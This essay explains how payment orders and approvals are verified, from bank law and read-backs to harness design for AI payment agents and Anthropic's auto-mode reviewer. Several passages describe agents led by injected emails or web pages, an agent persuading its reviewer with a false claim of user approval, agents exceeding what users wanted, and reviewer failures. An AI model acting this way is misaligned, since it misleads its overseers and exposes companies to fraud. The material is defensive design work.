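People have long relied on recognizing a voice, and software can now copy one from a short recording. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned 220 people's voices with a commercial service. They played listeners pairs of recordings and asked whether the same person was speaking. The median listener answered yes for:

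- 100 percent of pairs from the same real person;
- 83 percent of pairs that matched a real person with their clone;
- 11 percent of pairs from two real people with similar voices.

As a rough estimate from these figures, recognizing the caller's voice multiplies the odds that the call is genuine by about nine (100/11) if the alternative is a human impostor with a similar voice, but by only 1.2 (100/83) if it is a clone. The listeners didn't know the speakers and had no warning about clones, so colleagues might do better. But in one experiment described in *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026), people identified a clone of a professor they knew in only 37 percent of cases.

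Listening for signs of a fake has a different drawback, which is that people also reject real voices. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 people who played an online game. Players identified 71.2 percent of fake voices, about the same as in a similar study in 2021. But they judged only 64.1 percent of real voices to be real, down from 72.7 percent in the earlier study. The two studies used different recordings, which may explain some of the drop.

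If one call in 1,000 is fake, a clerk with those error rates would wrongly accuse about 500 genuine callers for every fake caught. Half the clips in the game were fake, so people are presumably less suspicious on ordinary calls. They would then accuse fewer genuine callers but miss more fakes. Müller and Choong's detection software was right 94.5 percent of the time, though they warn that such software often fails on voice generators it hasn't encountered.

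Video doesn't solve the problem either. Participants in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) identified 72 percent of fake videos. They were as confident when judging fakes as when judging real videos, so a clerk can't rely on feeling unsure as a sign that a video is fake.

Voice cloning is much less effective against a callback, because the clerk relies on the call reaching the supplier's number and doesn't need to recognize whoever answers. An attacker would have to take over the number, for example by SIM swapping, which moves a victim's mobile number to the attacker's phone. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 971 complaints of SIM swapping.

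### Who bears the loss

When a bank pays out on a fraudulent order, either the bank or its customer loses the money. In the United States, the rules for business wire transfers are in Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have adopted. In late 2025, a federal appeals court was considering whether Article 4A also governs consumers' wire transfers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025).

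Under the older law of written orders, a bank that paid on a forged signature normally bore the loss, however skillful the forgery, unless the customer was at fault. Geva (2014), in *Electronic Verification of Wire Payment Orders*, explains why that rule fits electronic orders poorly. A signature belongs to one person, so checking it identifies the signer. A correct code shows only that someone followed the agreed procedure. Article 4A therefore divides the risk of an unauthorized order:

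- The bank bears the loss to begin with.
- The customer bears it if the two had agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank proves that it followed the procedure in good faith. The bank must also have respected any agreed restrictions on payments.
- The bank bears it after all if the customer proves that the fraud was the work of an outsider who got nothing needed for it from the customer's people or systems.

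Section 201 defines a security procedure as a procedure that the bank and customer agree on to verify that an order is the customer's, or to detect errors in it. Codes, encryption and callbacks can qualify. Comparing a signature with a specimen does not qualify by itself, so a bank that does nothing more can't shift the loss of a forgery to its customer. This seems sensible, since anyone with a signed letter can copy the signature.

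New York's amended version of the rule, the New York State Senate's *Section 4-A-201. Security Procedure* (2025), took effect on June 3, 2026. Under it, requiring an order to come from a known email address, IP address or telephone number is also not enough by itself to count as a security procedure. The amendment adds "sounds" and "biometrics" to the methods a procedure may use. A bank that relied on voice recognition would still have to show that this was commercially reasonable, and voice cloning makes that harder to show.

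A judge decides whether a procedure is commercially reasonable. The New York State Senate's *Section 4-A-202. Authorized and Verified Payment Orders* (2025) lists what the judge must consider: the customer's wishes, the usual size, type and frequency of its payments, the alternatives the bank offered, and what similar banks and customers use. If a customer turns down a reasonable procedure and agrees in writing to be bound by a weaker one, the weaker one also counts as reasonable.

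A 2012 appeals court decision about a company called Patco shows that more checking can be less reasonable. Patco's bank asked it security questions on every transaction of a dollar or more. According to the law firm Carlton Fields, the court found that this substantially increased the risk of fraud, because customers who constantly give the same answers give thieves more chances to steal them. In a more recent case, Hegira v. Fifth Third Bank, Hegira pointed to the bank's fraud scoring and alerts. The ABA Banking Journal reports that the court dismissed the claim because Hegira hadn't identified any procedure that it and the bank had agreed to use.

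None of this helps a customer whose own staff were fooled. In a 2023 case, Niram v. Sterling National Bank, employees followed fraudulent instructions from a compromised email account. According to ALFA International (2026), a network of law firms, the court held that the company had authorized the payments because those employees had the authority to make transfers. The University at Buffalo School of Law's *Bank Liability for Fraudulent Wire Transfers* gives the general rule that the bank owes a refund only if an order was neither authorized nor effective under the security procedure.

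A company whose AI agent is fooled would probably do no better. The agent would log in with valid credentials and follow the agreed procedure, and the bank would have done its part. So the company has to check the order itself before it reaches the bank.

### When a check is worth its cost

In 2025 the FBI received 24,768 complaints of business email compromise, in which criminals impersonate or take over business email accounts to redirect payments. Reported losses averaged about $123,000 per complaint and totaled $3.05 billion, up from $2.77 billion in 2024. Complaints that mentioned AI accounted for only about $30 million of the losses. Victims often can't tell whether a criminal used AI, so the true figure is probably higher, but criminals can evidently still succeed with an ordinary email.

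Checking everything would be expensive, though. A simple rule is to confirm an order when

p × A × q > c,

where p is the chance that the order is fraudulent, A is the amount at risk, q is the chance that the check would catch the fraud, and c is the cost of the check. If p is 0.001, q is 0.9 and c is $10, the check is worth making for amounts above 10 / (0.001 × 0.9), or about $11,000. These numbers are illustrative, as are all those in this table:

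| Situation | p | q | c | Confirm above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary payment | 0.001 | 0.9 | $10 | $11,000 |
| Payment to a newly changed account | 0.05 | 0.9 | $10 | $220 |
| The same, using the number in the email | 0.05 | 0.01 | $10 | $20,000 |
| Ordinary payment with a 10-cent automated check | 0.001 | 0.9 | $0.10 | $110 |

It is therefore worth calling to confirm a change of bank details for almost any business payment. As the third row shows, a check that the attacker can answer costs as much as an independent one and catches almost nothing. It may even do harm by removing a clerk's remaining doubts, as the video conference did at Arup.

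The amount at risk also depends on whether the company could get the money back. In 2025 the FBI tried to freeze stolen funds in 3,900 fraud cases of various kinds, and froze 58 percent of the money. In one successful case, a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to an account that the receiving bank had already frozen over an earlier fraud. That bank asked the sending bank to confirm the instructions, which proved to be fraudulent, and the sending bank recalled the payment. Such recoveries depend on speed. *Banking and Bookkeeping* concludes that institutions should put more effort into prevention where detection is likely to be late and recovery difficult.

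Since a fraudster can split a payment to stay below any fixed threshold, the company should add up what it sends to a new account over some period and apply the rule to the total.

### Agents that stop and ask

Several AI products pause for confirmation before certain actions. At its launch in July 2025, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent asked the user before making a purchase, required the user to watch while it sent email, and refused to make bank transfers. Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, released as a trial the next month, asked before publishing something, buying something or sharing personal data. Google said in December 2025 that agents in its Chrome browser would also pause before making payments or purchases, sending messages, or visiting banking or medical sites. Companies revise these rules often, and users can relax some of them.

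These pauses mainly check whether the user wants the action. That is useful when an agent has misunderstood a request or obeyed a command hidden in a web page. It doesn't help much with the supplier's email, because the clerk knows no more than the agent about where the supplier banks. A confirmation has to come from someone who knows the fact from another source.

The attacker must also be unable to influence the question. Suppose the agent has read a fraudulent email and texts the finance director, "Supplier's new bank details verified. OK to pay $48,000?" The director's phone is a separate channel from the email, but the email influenced what the agent wrote, so the director would be relying on the fraudster's version of events.

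The harness can prevent this. It should take the director's number from settings that the agent can't change, and fill in the question from the pending payment itself, including the old and new account numbers. The reply should go straight to the harness, which applies it to that payment only. The model can still suggest a check, but it can't choose whom the harness asks or what counts as a yes. These measures don't ensure that the director reads the question properly.

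Asking a second agent doesn't replace checking through a second channel if both agents have read the same email. Asking through the account in doubt doesn't work either, though two agents in Shapira and colleagues' study did this. A company can avoid that mistake by registering a second contact for each principal in advance.

An agent that runs overnight may have nobody to ask, so it should hold the doubtful payment, keep processing invoices it has no reason to doubt, and leave a request for confirmation in the morning. If nobody replies, the payment should stay on hold. The agent may contact a deputy the company has named in advance, but never someone whose contact details it finds in an email, however urgent the message.

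Waiting usually costs little. If the supplier charged 1 percent a month for late payment, the $48,000 invoice would cost the company about $16 a day. If there were a 5 percent chance that the new account belonged to a fraudster, paying at once would cost $2,400 on average. Both percentages are illustrative, but waiting would still cost less even if either were far off. An order to close a valve in a chemical plant is different, because a night's delay could be more dangerous than acting on a false order.

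### The supplier's new account

The harness holds the $48,000 payment because the new account isn't in the supplier register. Someone in the accounts department then calls the supplier, using a number that was in the register before the email arrived, and asks which account to pay.

If the supplier gives the new account number, the employee enters it in the register along with a record of the call. This is the special procedure that Clark and Wilson's model requires. If the supplier knows nothing about a change, the company keeps the old account and warns the supplier that someone is using its name, and perhaps its mailbox. If nobody answers, the agent pays the other invoices and holds this one.

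The harness should separately check with the director that the payment was approved, as the purchasing agent claims, because the supplier can confirm only its own account details. The director can confirm that the company wants to pay, but probably doesn't know where the supplier banks. If the director approved the payment before the account changed, the harness should ask again, naming the new account.

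The callback would stop an impostor who controlled only the supplier's email, but not a dishonest employee in the supplier's accounts office, who could answer the phone and confirm a bank account of their own.

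## Making sure the approved action is the one carried out

Suppose the supplier confirms its new account by phone, and the finance director approves the $48,000 payment with a valid signature. The company now knows who gave the approval, but it still has to make sure the agent sends the payment the director agreed to. A program could change the account number after the director signs, or the director's screen could show different details from those of the payment awaiting approval. Checking the director's identity again wouldn't reveal either problem, because the approval did come from the director.

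Institutions therefore confirm the content of an order as well as its sender. Some of their oldest methods are for spoken orders, which are more likely to be misheard than forged.

### Reading an order back

When an air traffic controller tells a pilot to change altitude, speed or direction, the pilot repeats the instruction and the controller listens for mistakes. This is called a read-back. It fails if the pilot repeats the instruction wrongly and the controller doesn't notice.

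*An Analysis of En Route Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, 1993) measured how often this happens. Four analysts listened to 47 hours of tape from eight US centers that direct aircraft between airports. They found 27 errors in 3,576 instructions, and controllers missed three of them. In one, the controller told a pilot to descend to 12,000 feet, the pilot read back 2,000, and the controller went on to give the local air pressure. Instructions with five or more pieces of information made up fewer than 5 percent of the total but about a quarter of the errors.

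A later study, *The Outcome of ATC Message Complexity on Pilot Readback Performance* (Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix, 2006), found worse results in busier airspace. It used 50 hours of recordings from five of the busiest US facilities that handle aircraft near airports. About 6 percent of read-backs contained a mistake, and controllers left 665 of the 723 mistakes uncorrected. This strict count included read-backs that only left out a word such as "heading". On a more lenient count, 1.3 percent of read-backs were wrong. But 128 of the mistakes were wrong numbers, and controllers corrected only 38 of those. Longer messages again led to more mistakes, which appeared in 4 percent of read-backs when the message covered one topic and 26 percent when it covered four.

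Missed read-back errors rarely cause accidents, partly because controllers also watch what the aircraft do. *Read Back Error Detection using Automatic Speech Recognition* (Chen, Kopald and colleagues, 2017) estimated that, at airport towers, one aircraft is on a runway without authorization for about every 407,000 read-back errors.

Software can catch some of the errors that controllers miss. In a case from *SCOPE* (2026), a language model caught a pilot reading back a heading of 30 when the controller had said 330. In *Readback Error Detection by Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding*, Helmke, Ondřej and colleagues describe a system that found 81 percent of the errors in real recordings from Icelandic airspace. They warn that controllers will probably start to ignore such a system if it raises too many false alarms.

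Hospitals use read-back for orders given by phone. The nurse writes the order down, reads back what is on the page, and acts on it only after the prescriber confirms. "Fifteen" and "fifty" sound alike, so a careful nurse also reads the dose digit by digit. The nurse reads from the page rather than from memory because the next nurse on duty will follow what is written.

Power-grid operators call their version three-part communication. One operator gives an instruction, the other repeats it, and the first confirms that the repetition is correct or gives the instruction again. US regulators approved the current form of this rule in 2015, following a recommendation from the investigation of the August 2003 blackout. According to the Federal Register (2015), operators must follow it without exception in an emergency, when they are presumably most tempted to skip it. NERC's *COM-002-4* (2017),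 the standard that contains the rule, lets the receiver repeat the instruction in different words. But Snohomish PUD's *Communications*, a utility's manual, requires the receiver to repeat the location, the equipment and the action exactly as spoken, since a small difference in any of these changes the action.

A read-back shows that the receiver heard the order correctly, but not that the order was right or that it came from a real controller. A controller who gives the wrong altitude will hear that altitude repeated back, and an impostor can confirm a read-back as easily as a real controller can.

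Even a perfect read-back from an agent may prove little, because a model can write "$48,000 to account 5520 7731" and then call the payment tool with a different number. This is another reason for the harness to fill in the question from the pending payment, as the nurse reads from the page.

### A code that works for one payment

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) requires a more precise link between an approval and an action, called dynamic linking. When a customer approves an online payment, the bank must tell the customer the amount and the payee. The approval must produce a code tied to that amount and payee, and changing either makes the code invalid. The bank may accept each code only once.

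The regulation leaves the method to the banks. One way is for the director's device and the bank to share a secret key k and compute

C = MAC(k; amount, account, n),

where MAC is a function that nobody can compute without the key, and n is a number used once. For the supplier's payment, the director's device computes C from 48,000, 5520 7731 and n. If a thief then changes the account to 9046 1183, the bank repeats the calculation with the thief's account, gets a different result and refuses to pay.

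That works only if the thief makes the change after the director approves. The table shows what happens if the change comes earlier.

| When the account changes | On the director's screen | In the code | In the order the bank receives | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the director approves | Supplier's account | Supplier's account | Thief's account | The bank refuses |
| After the screen displays it, but before the device computes the code | Supplier's account | Thief's account | Thief's account | The bank pays the thief |
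| In the original email | Thief's account | Thief's account | Thief's account | The bank pays the thief |

Calling the supplier back can catch a false bank account in the email. The regulation separately requires banks to protect the information they display to the customer throughout the approval, to prevent a mismatch between the screen and the code.

The rule has gaps that matter to a company paying many invoices. When a customer approves a batch of payments, the code has to cover the total and the list of payees, but the wording doesn't require it to cover how much each payee gets. Banks may also skip the procedure for some payments, including those of up to €30 and those to payees on a list the customer has already approved. Dedicated business payment systems can be exempt if regulators consider them at least as secure.

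According to the EBA's *Definition of payee for dynamic linking*, guidance from the EU's banking regulator, the code can contain part of the payee's account number or none of it, as long as a change of payee invalidates the code. A code computed only from the last four digits would stay valid if the payment were switched to another account ending in the same four digits, so the bank would also need to compare the order with a record of the original payment.

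### The Bybit theft

On February 21, 2025, thieves took about $1.46 billion in cryptocurrency from Bybit, a Dubai-based exchange, in the largest cryptocurrency theft on record. The money was in a "cold" wallet, one whose keys the owner keeps offline, and at least three people had to sign before any of it could move. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) explains that the attackers altered what the signers saw.

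Bybit collected the signatures through a web page run by another company, Safe. The security firm Sygnia investigated the theft for Bybit, and its findings, reported in The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* and elsewhere, give this sequence:

1. The attackers took control of a Safe developer's computer.
2. They used it to add malicious code to Safe's web page. The code was aimed specifically at Bybit's signers.
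3. Bybit's staff began a routine transfer from the cold wallet to a "warm" one.
4. The page showed the signers the transfer they expected, but sent a different transaction to their signing devices.
5. The signers approved it, which gave the attackers control of the wallet. They emptied it, taking 401,347 ether among other assets.
6. Two minutes after the theft, the malicious code was gone from Safe's page, as Sikder (2025), in *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds*, reports.

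Investigators attributed the theft to the Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking team. The signers had the authority to move the money, and their signatures were real. CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis* relays the account of one signer, apparently Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, who said he had checked that the web address was Safe's, which it was. He had not checked the transaction on his hardware wallet, a small device that holds the key and has its own screen. That screen was probably the only display the attackers didn't control.

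A false display can come from the server or from the approver's own machine, and a company has to protect both. On the day of the Bybit theft, Trail of Bits' *The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) suggested that the attackers had compromised the signers' devices, but Sygnia later found no breach of Bybit's systems. In a similar theft of about $50 million from Radiant Capital in October 2024, the attackers did compromise developers' devices and made Safe's page display legitimate data on them.

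A signature commits the signer to a piece of data, but the signer knows what that data means only from a display, so the display has to be as trustworthy as the signature. Stronger cryptography would not have prevented the Bybit theft, and neither would a fourth signer looking at the same page. Blockworks' *$1.4B Bybit hack raises questions over Safe's transaction security* (2025) advised signers to check the raw transaction data. This is sound advice but difficult to follow, because raw data is hard to read. An independent device that translates the data into an amount and a recipient would be better.

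### What an agent's permission prompt should show

AI agents ask for approval through permission prompts. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked before changing any file or running any command, unless the user had chosen other settings. A prompt can show the exact command or the agent's own description of what it is about to do.

A description of an action is easier to read than the action itself, but a malicious email can influence the description. When Anthropic built an automatic reviewer for Claude Code, it gave the reviewer the user's messages and the agent's exact actions, but removed the agent's comments and the results of its tools. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent could otherwise talk the reviewer into a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had already approved. In Anthropic's tests, the reviewer did worse when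 it could read the comments and tool results. An agent could presumably persuade a human reviewer in the same way.

A prompt can show the exact command, such as "python cleanup.py", without showing the user what the script deletes. Anthropic's reviewer therefore also examines the script if the agent wrote it, but few users would do that dozens of times a day.

Payments are easier because they have only a few fields that matter. Ordinary software can turn those fields into a readable sentence without help from the model, so the prompt can be both exact and clear.

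### Do people read the prompts?

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users approved 93 percent of Claude Code's prompts. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August, put the rate at 97 percent. These rates don't prove that users were careless, since most of the commands were probably safe. Users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude presented for approval. They may read plans more closely than commands, but rejecting a plan is also a normal way to ask for changes.

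In one experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. This drop is consistent with people getting used to clicking "approve," but the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the faster clickers. The testers also had less reason to be careful than most users, because they weren't working on their own projects.

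The automatic reviewer blocked 89.0 percent of the same commands and missed 116, of which the testers caught six. Requiring both a tester and the reviewer to approve every command would therefore have raised the share blocked to only 89.6 percent.

Many users had already found ways to avoid the prompts. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that allowed some commands without asking. Most of these rules were broad enough to let almost anything through. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts turned off.

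Developers have responded by having agents ask for approval less often. In late 2025 Anthropic added a sandbox, which isolates the agent's tools so that it can do more without asking. In March 2026 it added the automatic reviewer as an optional setting called auto mode (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). Claude can read files and edit those in the project without review, and a separate model checks most other actions. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to decide. In August Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. OpenAI's Codex has a similar setting called Auto-review.

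### Fewer prompts, or more?

The case for fewer prompts is that users have limited attention. A user who can examine ten actions a day properly will answer by reflex if a program asks about two hundred. There will also be a formal record that the user approved everything, which may falsely reassure a company. Data from real use fits this argument. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

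The argument against using an automatic reviewer is that it also makes mistakes, and nobody sees the actions it wrongly allows. In the March tests, it missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognized the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission for the action. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not approved overwriting the project's history.

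An attacker can also practice against an automatic reviewer that thousands of companies use. Someone who reads every prompt carefully would do better than the average tester, and Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backward for them. It still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to live systems. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* uses auto mode for all of their own coding but switches back to manual approval for work that affects other teams.

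For routine coding, the evidence favors fewer approval prompts. A company that pays invoices can use fixed rules to decide when to ask for approval, without needing a model to judge which payments are dangerous, because the important facts are the amount and the account. Its harness could let a $300 payment to a long-standing account go through, but always ask about a large payment or a changed account.

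### The screen for the $48,000 payment

The director's approval screen could look like this:

| Line | What the director sees | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | $48,000.00 | The pending payment |
| Account | 5520 7731 | The pending payment |
| Change | **New account.** Replaces 3104 2290 | The supplier register |
| Check | Accounts department called the supplier on Tuesday, using a number already on file | The record of the call |
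| Purpose | Invoice 1187, goods received | The purchasing records |
| Effect | Approves this payment only, until 5 p.m. today | The harness's rules |

The screen leaves out the agent's explanation and the purchasing agent's claim that the director has already approved. Chen and colleagues asked ten retired controllers what a warning about a read-back error should display. The controllers wanted to see the order and the read-back with the differences marked, but they rejected a suggested response because it took too much of the decision away from them. For the same reason, the director's screen marks the changed account but makes no recommendation.

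When the director approves, the phone signs these details, and the harness runs the payment tool only if the agent's request matches them. If someone changes the supplier's account again before 5 p.m., the approval no longer applies.

The display needs as much protection as the signing key. It should run in an app that the agent can't modify, on a phone that the agent can't reach. Whoever updates the app could still falsify the display, as the attackers did with Safe's page, so the bank should show the amount and account again in its own app before it releases the money. A thief would then have to falsify two displays from different companies.

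These checks don't help if the director has stopped reading the requests before approving them. The company can test for this in much the way Anthropic did, by occasionally showing the director a payment with an obvious fault, such as an account that doesn't match the record of the call. The director should know that such tests happen, and the harness must never send money for a test payment. If the director approves several test payments, the company is probably asking for approval too often or showing too much at once.

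## Requiring two people, or two systems, to agree

The finance director can approve the $48,000 payment alone. If the director is dishonest, or approves everything out of habit, the signature will still be valid and the bank will pay. Organizations reduce this risk with dual authorization, which requires two parties to agree to an action.

### Two signatures or two jobs

*Banking and Bookkeeping* describes two ways to divide responsibility. One is dual control, in which two people approve the same act. Anderson's example is a letter of guarantee, in which one bank promises to cover the loss if another bank's loan goes bad. A crook with a false guarantee has time to empty the loan account, because the bank watching the account isn't the one whose money is at risk. The guarantor may not hear of the fraud until the borrower defaults, when little is left to recover. A bank therefore shouldn't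 let a manager issue a guarantee alone.

Under separation of duties, different people handle different parts of a transaction. For example, the clerk who compares a company's invoices with its orders and delivery records doesn't decide what to buy, place the orders, receive the goods or sign the checks. The cost later appears on the monthly statement of the manager who decided to buy, and that manager's boss reviews the accounts. To go unnoticed, a false invoice has to match records that several people made while doing their own jobs.

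Anderson often prefers separation of duties. A technician who runs a payment system might create two fictitious users and have them approve a large payment together. The system would record two approvals, and the fraud would be discovered only a day or two later, when the books didn't balance. Outsiders can also produce two approvals by taking over two clerks' computers. If both computers have the same software and updates, taking over the second may be hardly more difficult than taking over the first. Separation divides knowledge as well as access, so fewer people know enough to steal money and hide the theft. It also doesn't depend on close colleagues continuing to distrust each other, which they find hard.

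Separation has its own drawbacks. Programmers have to build it into each application, where it may get less testing than a standard approval feature. Some people also have to understand the whole system, and Anderson estimates that a real bank has thirty or forty people it has to trust.

Failing to divide one task between two people can be enough to allow a fraud. At one bank, where nobody audited changes of address, a cashier found that he could change a customer's address, issue an extra bank card, and change the address back. Similarly, an employee who could both edit a company's supplier register and approve payments could change a supplier's account number, approve a payment, and change the number back. The company should therefore give those two jobs to different people.

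### Two keys and two votes

Nobody can recall a nuclear missile after launch, so the armed forces rely heavily on dual control. The two officers in a US missile crew must turn their keys at the same time, at consoles too far apart for one person to work both. Knight-Boyle explains that a squadron of 50 missiles has five such crews. A crew votes to launch by turning its keys, and a launch requires two votes. A rogue launch would therefore take at least four officers, who would also need the unlock codes that come with a genuine order.

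The vote also guards against refusal. Knight-Boyle notes that the launch would go ahead even if six of the ten officers refused, but this is true only if the six make up three whole crews. One officer can block their own crew's vote, so four officers in four different crews could stop the launch.

The number of votes required is a compromise between the risk of acting without a genuine order and the risk of failing to act on one. Suppose, for illustration, that each crew independently has a 1 percent chance of voting without a genuine order and a 10 percent chance of failing to vote when there is one.

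| Votes needed, out of five | Chance of a launch without a genuine order | Chance that a genuine order fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.001% | 0.9% |
| 5 | Almost none | 41% |

Requiring votes from two of the five crews makes both a wrongful launch and the blocking of a lawful one unlikely. Requiring all five votes would make a wrongful launch almost impossible, but it would let a single crew stop a lawful one.

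Sometimes people want that veto. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, US destroyers dropped practice depth charges near a Soviet submarine to force it to the surface. According to *Nuclear Command and Control*, the submarine's captain thought war had begun and that he should fire a nuclear torpedo. All three senior officers on board had to agree, and one of them, Vasily Arkhipov, refused. If only two of the three had needed to agree, the captain might have been able to fire.

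For routine invoices, a company would probably require approval from any two of three approvers, so it can still pay its suppliers when one is on vacation. For an action it can't undo, it might prefer to give every approver a veto.

### Splitting a secret

Someone could tamper with a launch console or payment program so that it miscounts approvals. Secret sharing removes this weakness by splitting the authorization code among several people, so that nobody has it until enough of them combine their parts.

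Suppose the code is 4821. One way to split it between two people is to give the first a random number, say 7306, and the second 7515. The two add up to 14821, and dropping the leading 1 leaves the code. Either number alone could belong with any code from 0000 to 9999, so each person still has 10,000 possibilities to try. Giving one person "48" and the other "21" would be worse, because each would have only 100 left to try.

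That method needs both people. In 1979 George Blakley and Adi Shamir independently found methods that work with any two members of a larger group. Suppose the code is 12. Draw a straight line that starts at a height of 12 and rises by 5 with each step to the right, and give each of three people one point on it:

- The first person's point is one step along, at height 17.
- The second person's point is two steps along, at height 22.
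- The third person's point is three steps along, at height 27.

Any two points determine the line. The first and third people can see that it rises by 10 over two steps, or 5 per step, so one step before 17 it was at 12. One point isn't enough, because a line through it could start at any height. Real systems do the arithmetic with remainders, so that a single point reveals nothing about where the line starts.

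Anderson extends the example to a rule that any two cabinet ministers, any three generals, or one minister and two generals can arm a weapon. Each minister gets a point on the line, and each general gets a point on a flat surface that contains the line. Three points determine the surface, which gives the code. This research was partly a response to a fear, from the late 1970s, that a Soviet strike on Washington could leave the US arsenal intact but with nobody able to use it.

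Splitting a secret also helps protect it from theft. Tests on a control device carried on airborne command posts showed that the explosion meant to destroy it left chip fragments a millimeter across. The designers then stored the key as two components more than a millimeter apart, so no fragment of that size could contain both.

Secret sharing ensures that enough parts were combined, but it can't ensure that the people holding them understood what they were approving. The Bybit theft showed the same problem with signatures.

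### When every check fails at once

Adding checkers can make undetected errors rare if each checker's misses are independent of the others'. Under that condition, if five people each miss 1 error in 10, all five will miss only 1 in 100,000.

But suppose a fifth of each person's misses have a cause that affects everyone, such as a mistake in the list they all work from. Those misses happen together, so all five people miss 2 percent of errors, or 1 in 50. In general, if n people each miss a fraction m of errors, and a share s of those misses has a common cause, then

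P(all miss) = sm + (1 − sm)qⁿ, where q = m(1 − s)/(1 − sm).

In the example, sm is 0.02 and the second term is less than 4 in a million. A sixth checker would shrink only the second term, which is already negligible.

On August 30, 2007, a US Air Force B-52 bomber flew from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana with six nuclear warheads that nobody knew were on board. It was supposed to carry twelve cruise missiles without warheads, six on a rack under each wing. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, traced the error to a change of plan in its *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008). Maintenance staff at Minot had changed the schedule to replace one of the two racks with another. The document that crews used for their daily work still listed the old rack, and nobody had removed its warheads.

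Missiles with and without warheads look the same from a distance, so four groups were each required to verify what was inside:

1. The crew that opened the storage building didn't check the missiles properly. This check should have taken about 45 minutes.
2. The crew that towed the missiles started connecting the trailer while the first crew was still at work, and didn't do its own check.
3. The aircraft's crew chief accepted the missiles without verifying them.
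4. The flight crew inspected only one rack, which happened to be the one without warheads, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call*.

Anderson adds that the driver was supposed to call in the missiles' identification numbers to a control center, where nobody bothered to check them. The warheads sat on the bomber for nine hours after it landed, until a crew at Barksdale followed the procedure and found them. *Air Force Nuclear Security* (2008), a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing record, says nobody noticed they were missing for over 36 hours. The Air Force temporarily took 90 people off nuclear duties.

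These failures had common causes. The groups presumably all expected missiles without warheads, and each could assume that another group had looked. Standards had also been slipping for years. Crews had once marked racks without warheads with placards and orange cones, but at Minot they used only a sheet of paper. Some airmen didn't think "verify" meant looking at the missile. The Air Force had also stopped requiring crews to record serial numbers and sign for bomber weapons at each handover, although it still required this for the warheads of land-based missiles.

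The Defense Science Board recommended bringing those signatures back. This makes sense because someone who has to write down a serial number has more reason to go and look at it than someone who only has to tick a box marked "verified." The crew at Barksdale looked inside the missiles, even though they too probably expected them to have no warheads.

### The second nurse

Hospitals often require two nurses to check a high-risk medicine. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a 2026 systematic review, points out that these checks can differ greatly. In an independent check, the second nurse might work out the dose from the prescription without knowing the first nurse's answer. In a "primed" check, the first nurse might hold up a syringe and say, "Five milliliters, right?" Both kinds of check leave the same two signatures in the record. The review lists interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded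 wards and the lack of a second nurse among the reasons nurses skip the check.

Hospitals use double-checking widely, but there is little evidence that it works. Schwappach, Taxis and Pfeiffer (2018) noted this in *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, and suggested that nurses' favorable attitudes may explain its spread.

Some studies find a benefit. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* reports a 30 percent lower risk of missed doses where nurses double-checked, though those nurses may also have been more careful in other ways. It also cites a systematic review that found insufficient evidence that two nurses make fewer errors than one. Most comparisons in that review hadn't established whether the nurses checked independently.

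*Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of 89 Italian units, shows how hard such data can be to interpret. Units that double-checked only high-risk drugs during preparation had six times the odds of reporting five or more errors a year as units that double-checked every drug. But units with no double-check weren't clearly different from those that checked every drug. If double-checking were the main cause, the units without it should have reported the most errors. Perhaps some units report their errors more faithfully than others.

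A second nurse may still catch errors, but a hospital can't multiply the two nurses' error rates and expect the result to match what happens on the ward.

### Are two models two parties?

A company could have a second AI model approve what the payments agent does. Studies have found that models' mistakes overlap a good deal, even when the models come from different developers.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. In one set of multiple-choice tests covering 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company gave the same wrong answer more often, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even from different companies.

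This matters when one model checks another. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it accepts wrong answers it would have given itself.

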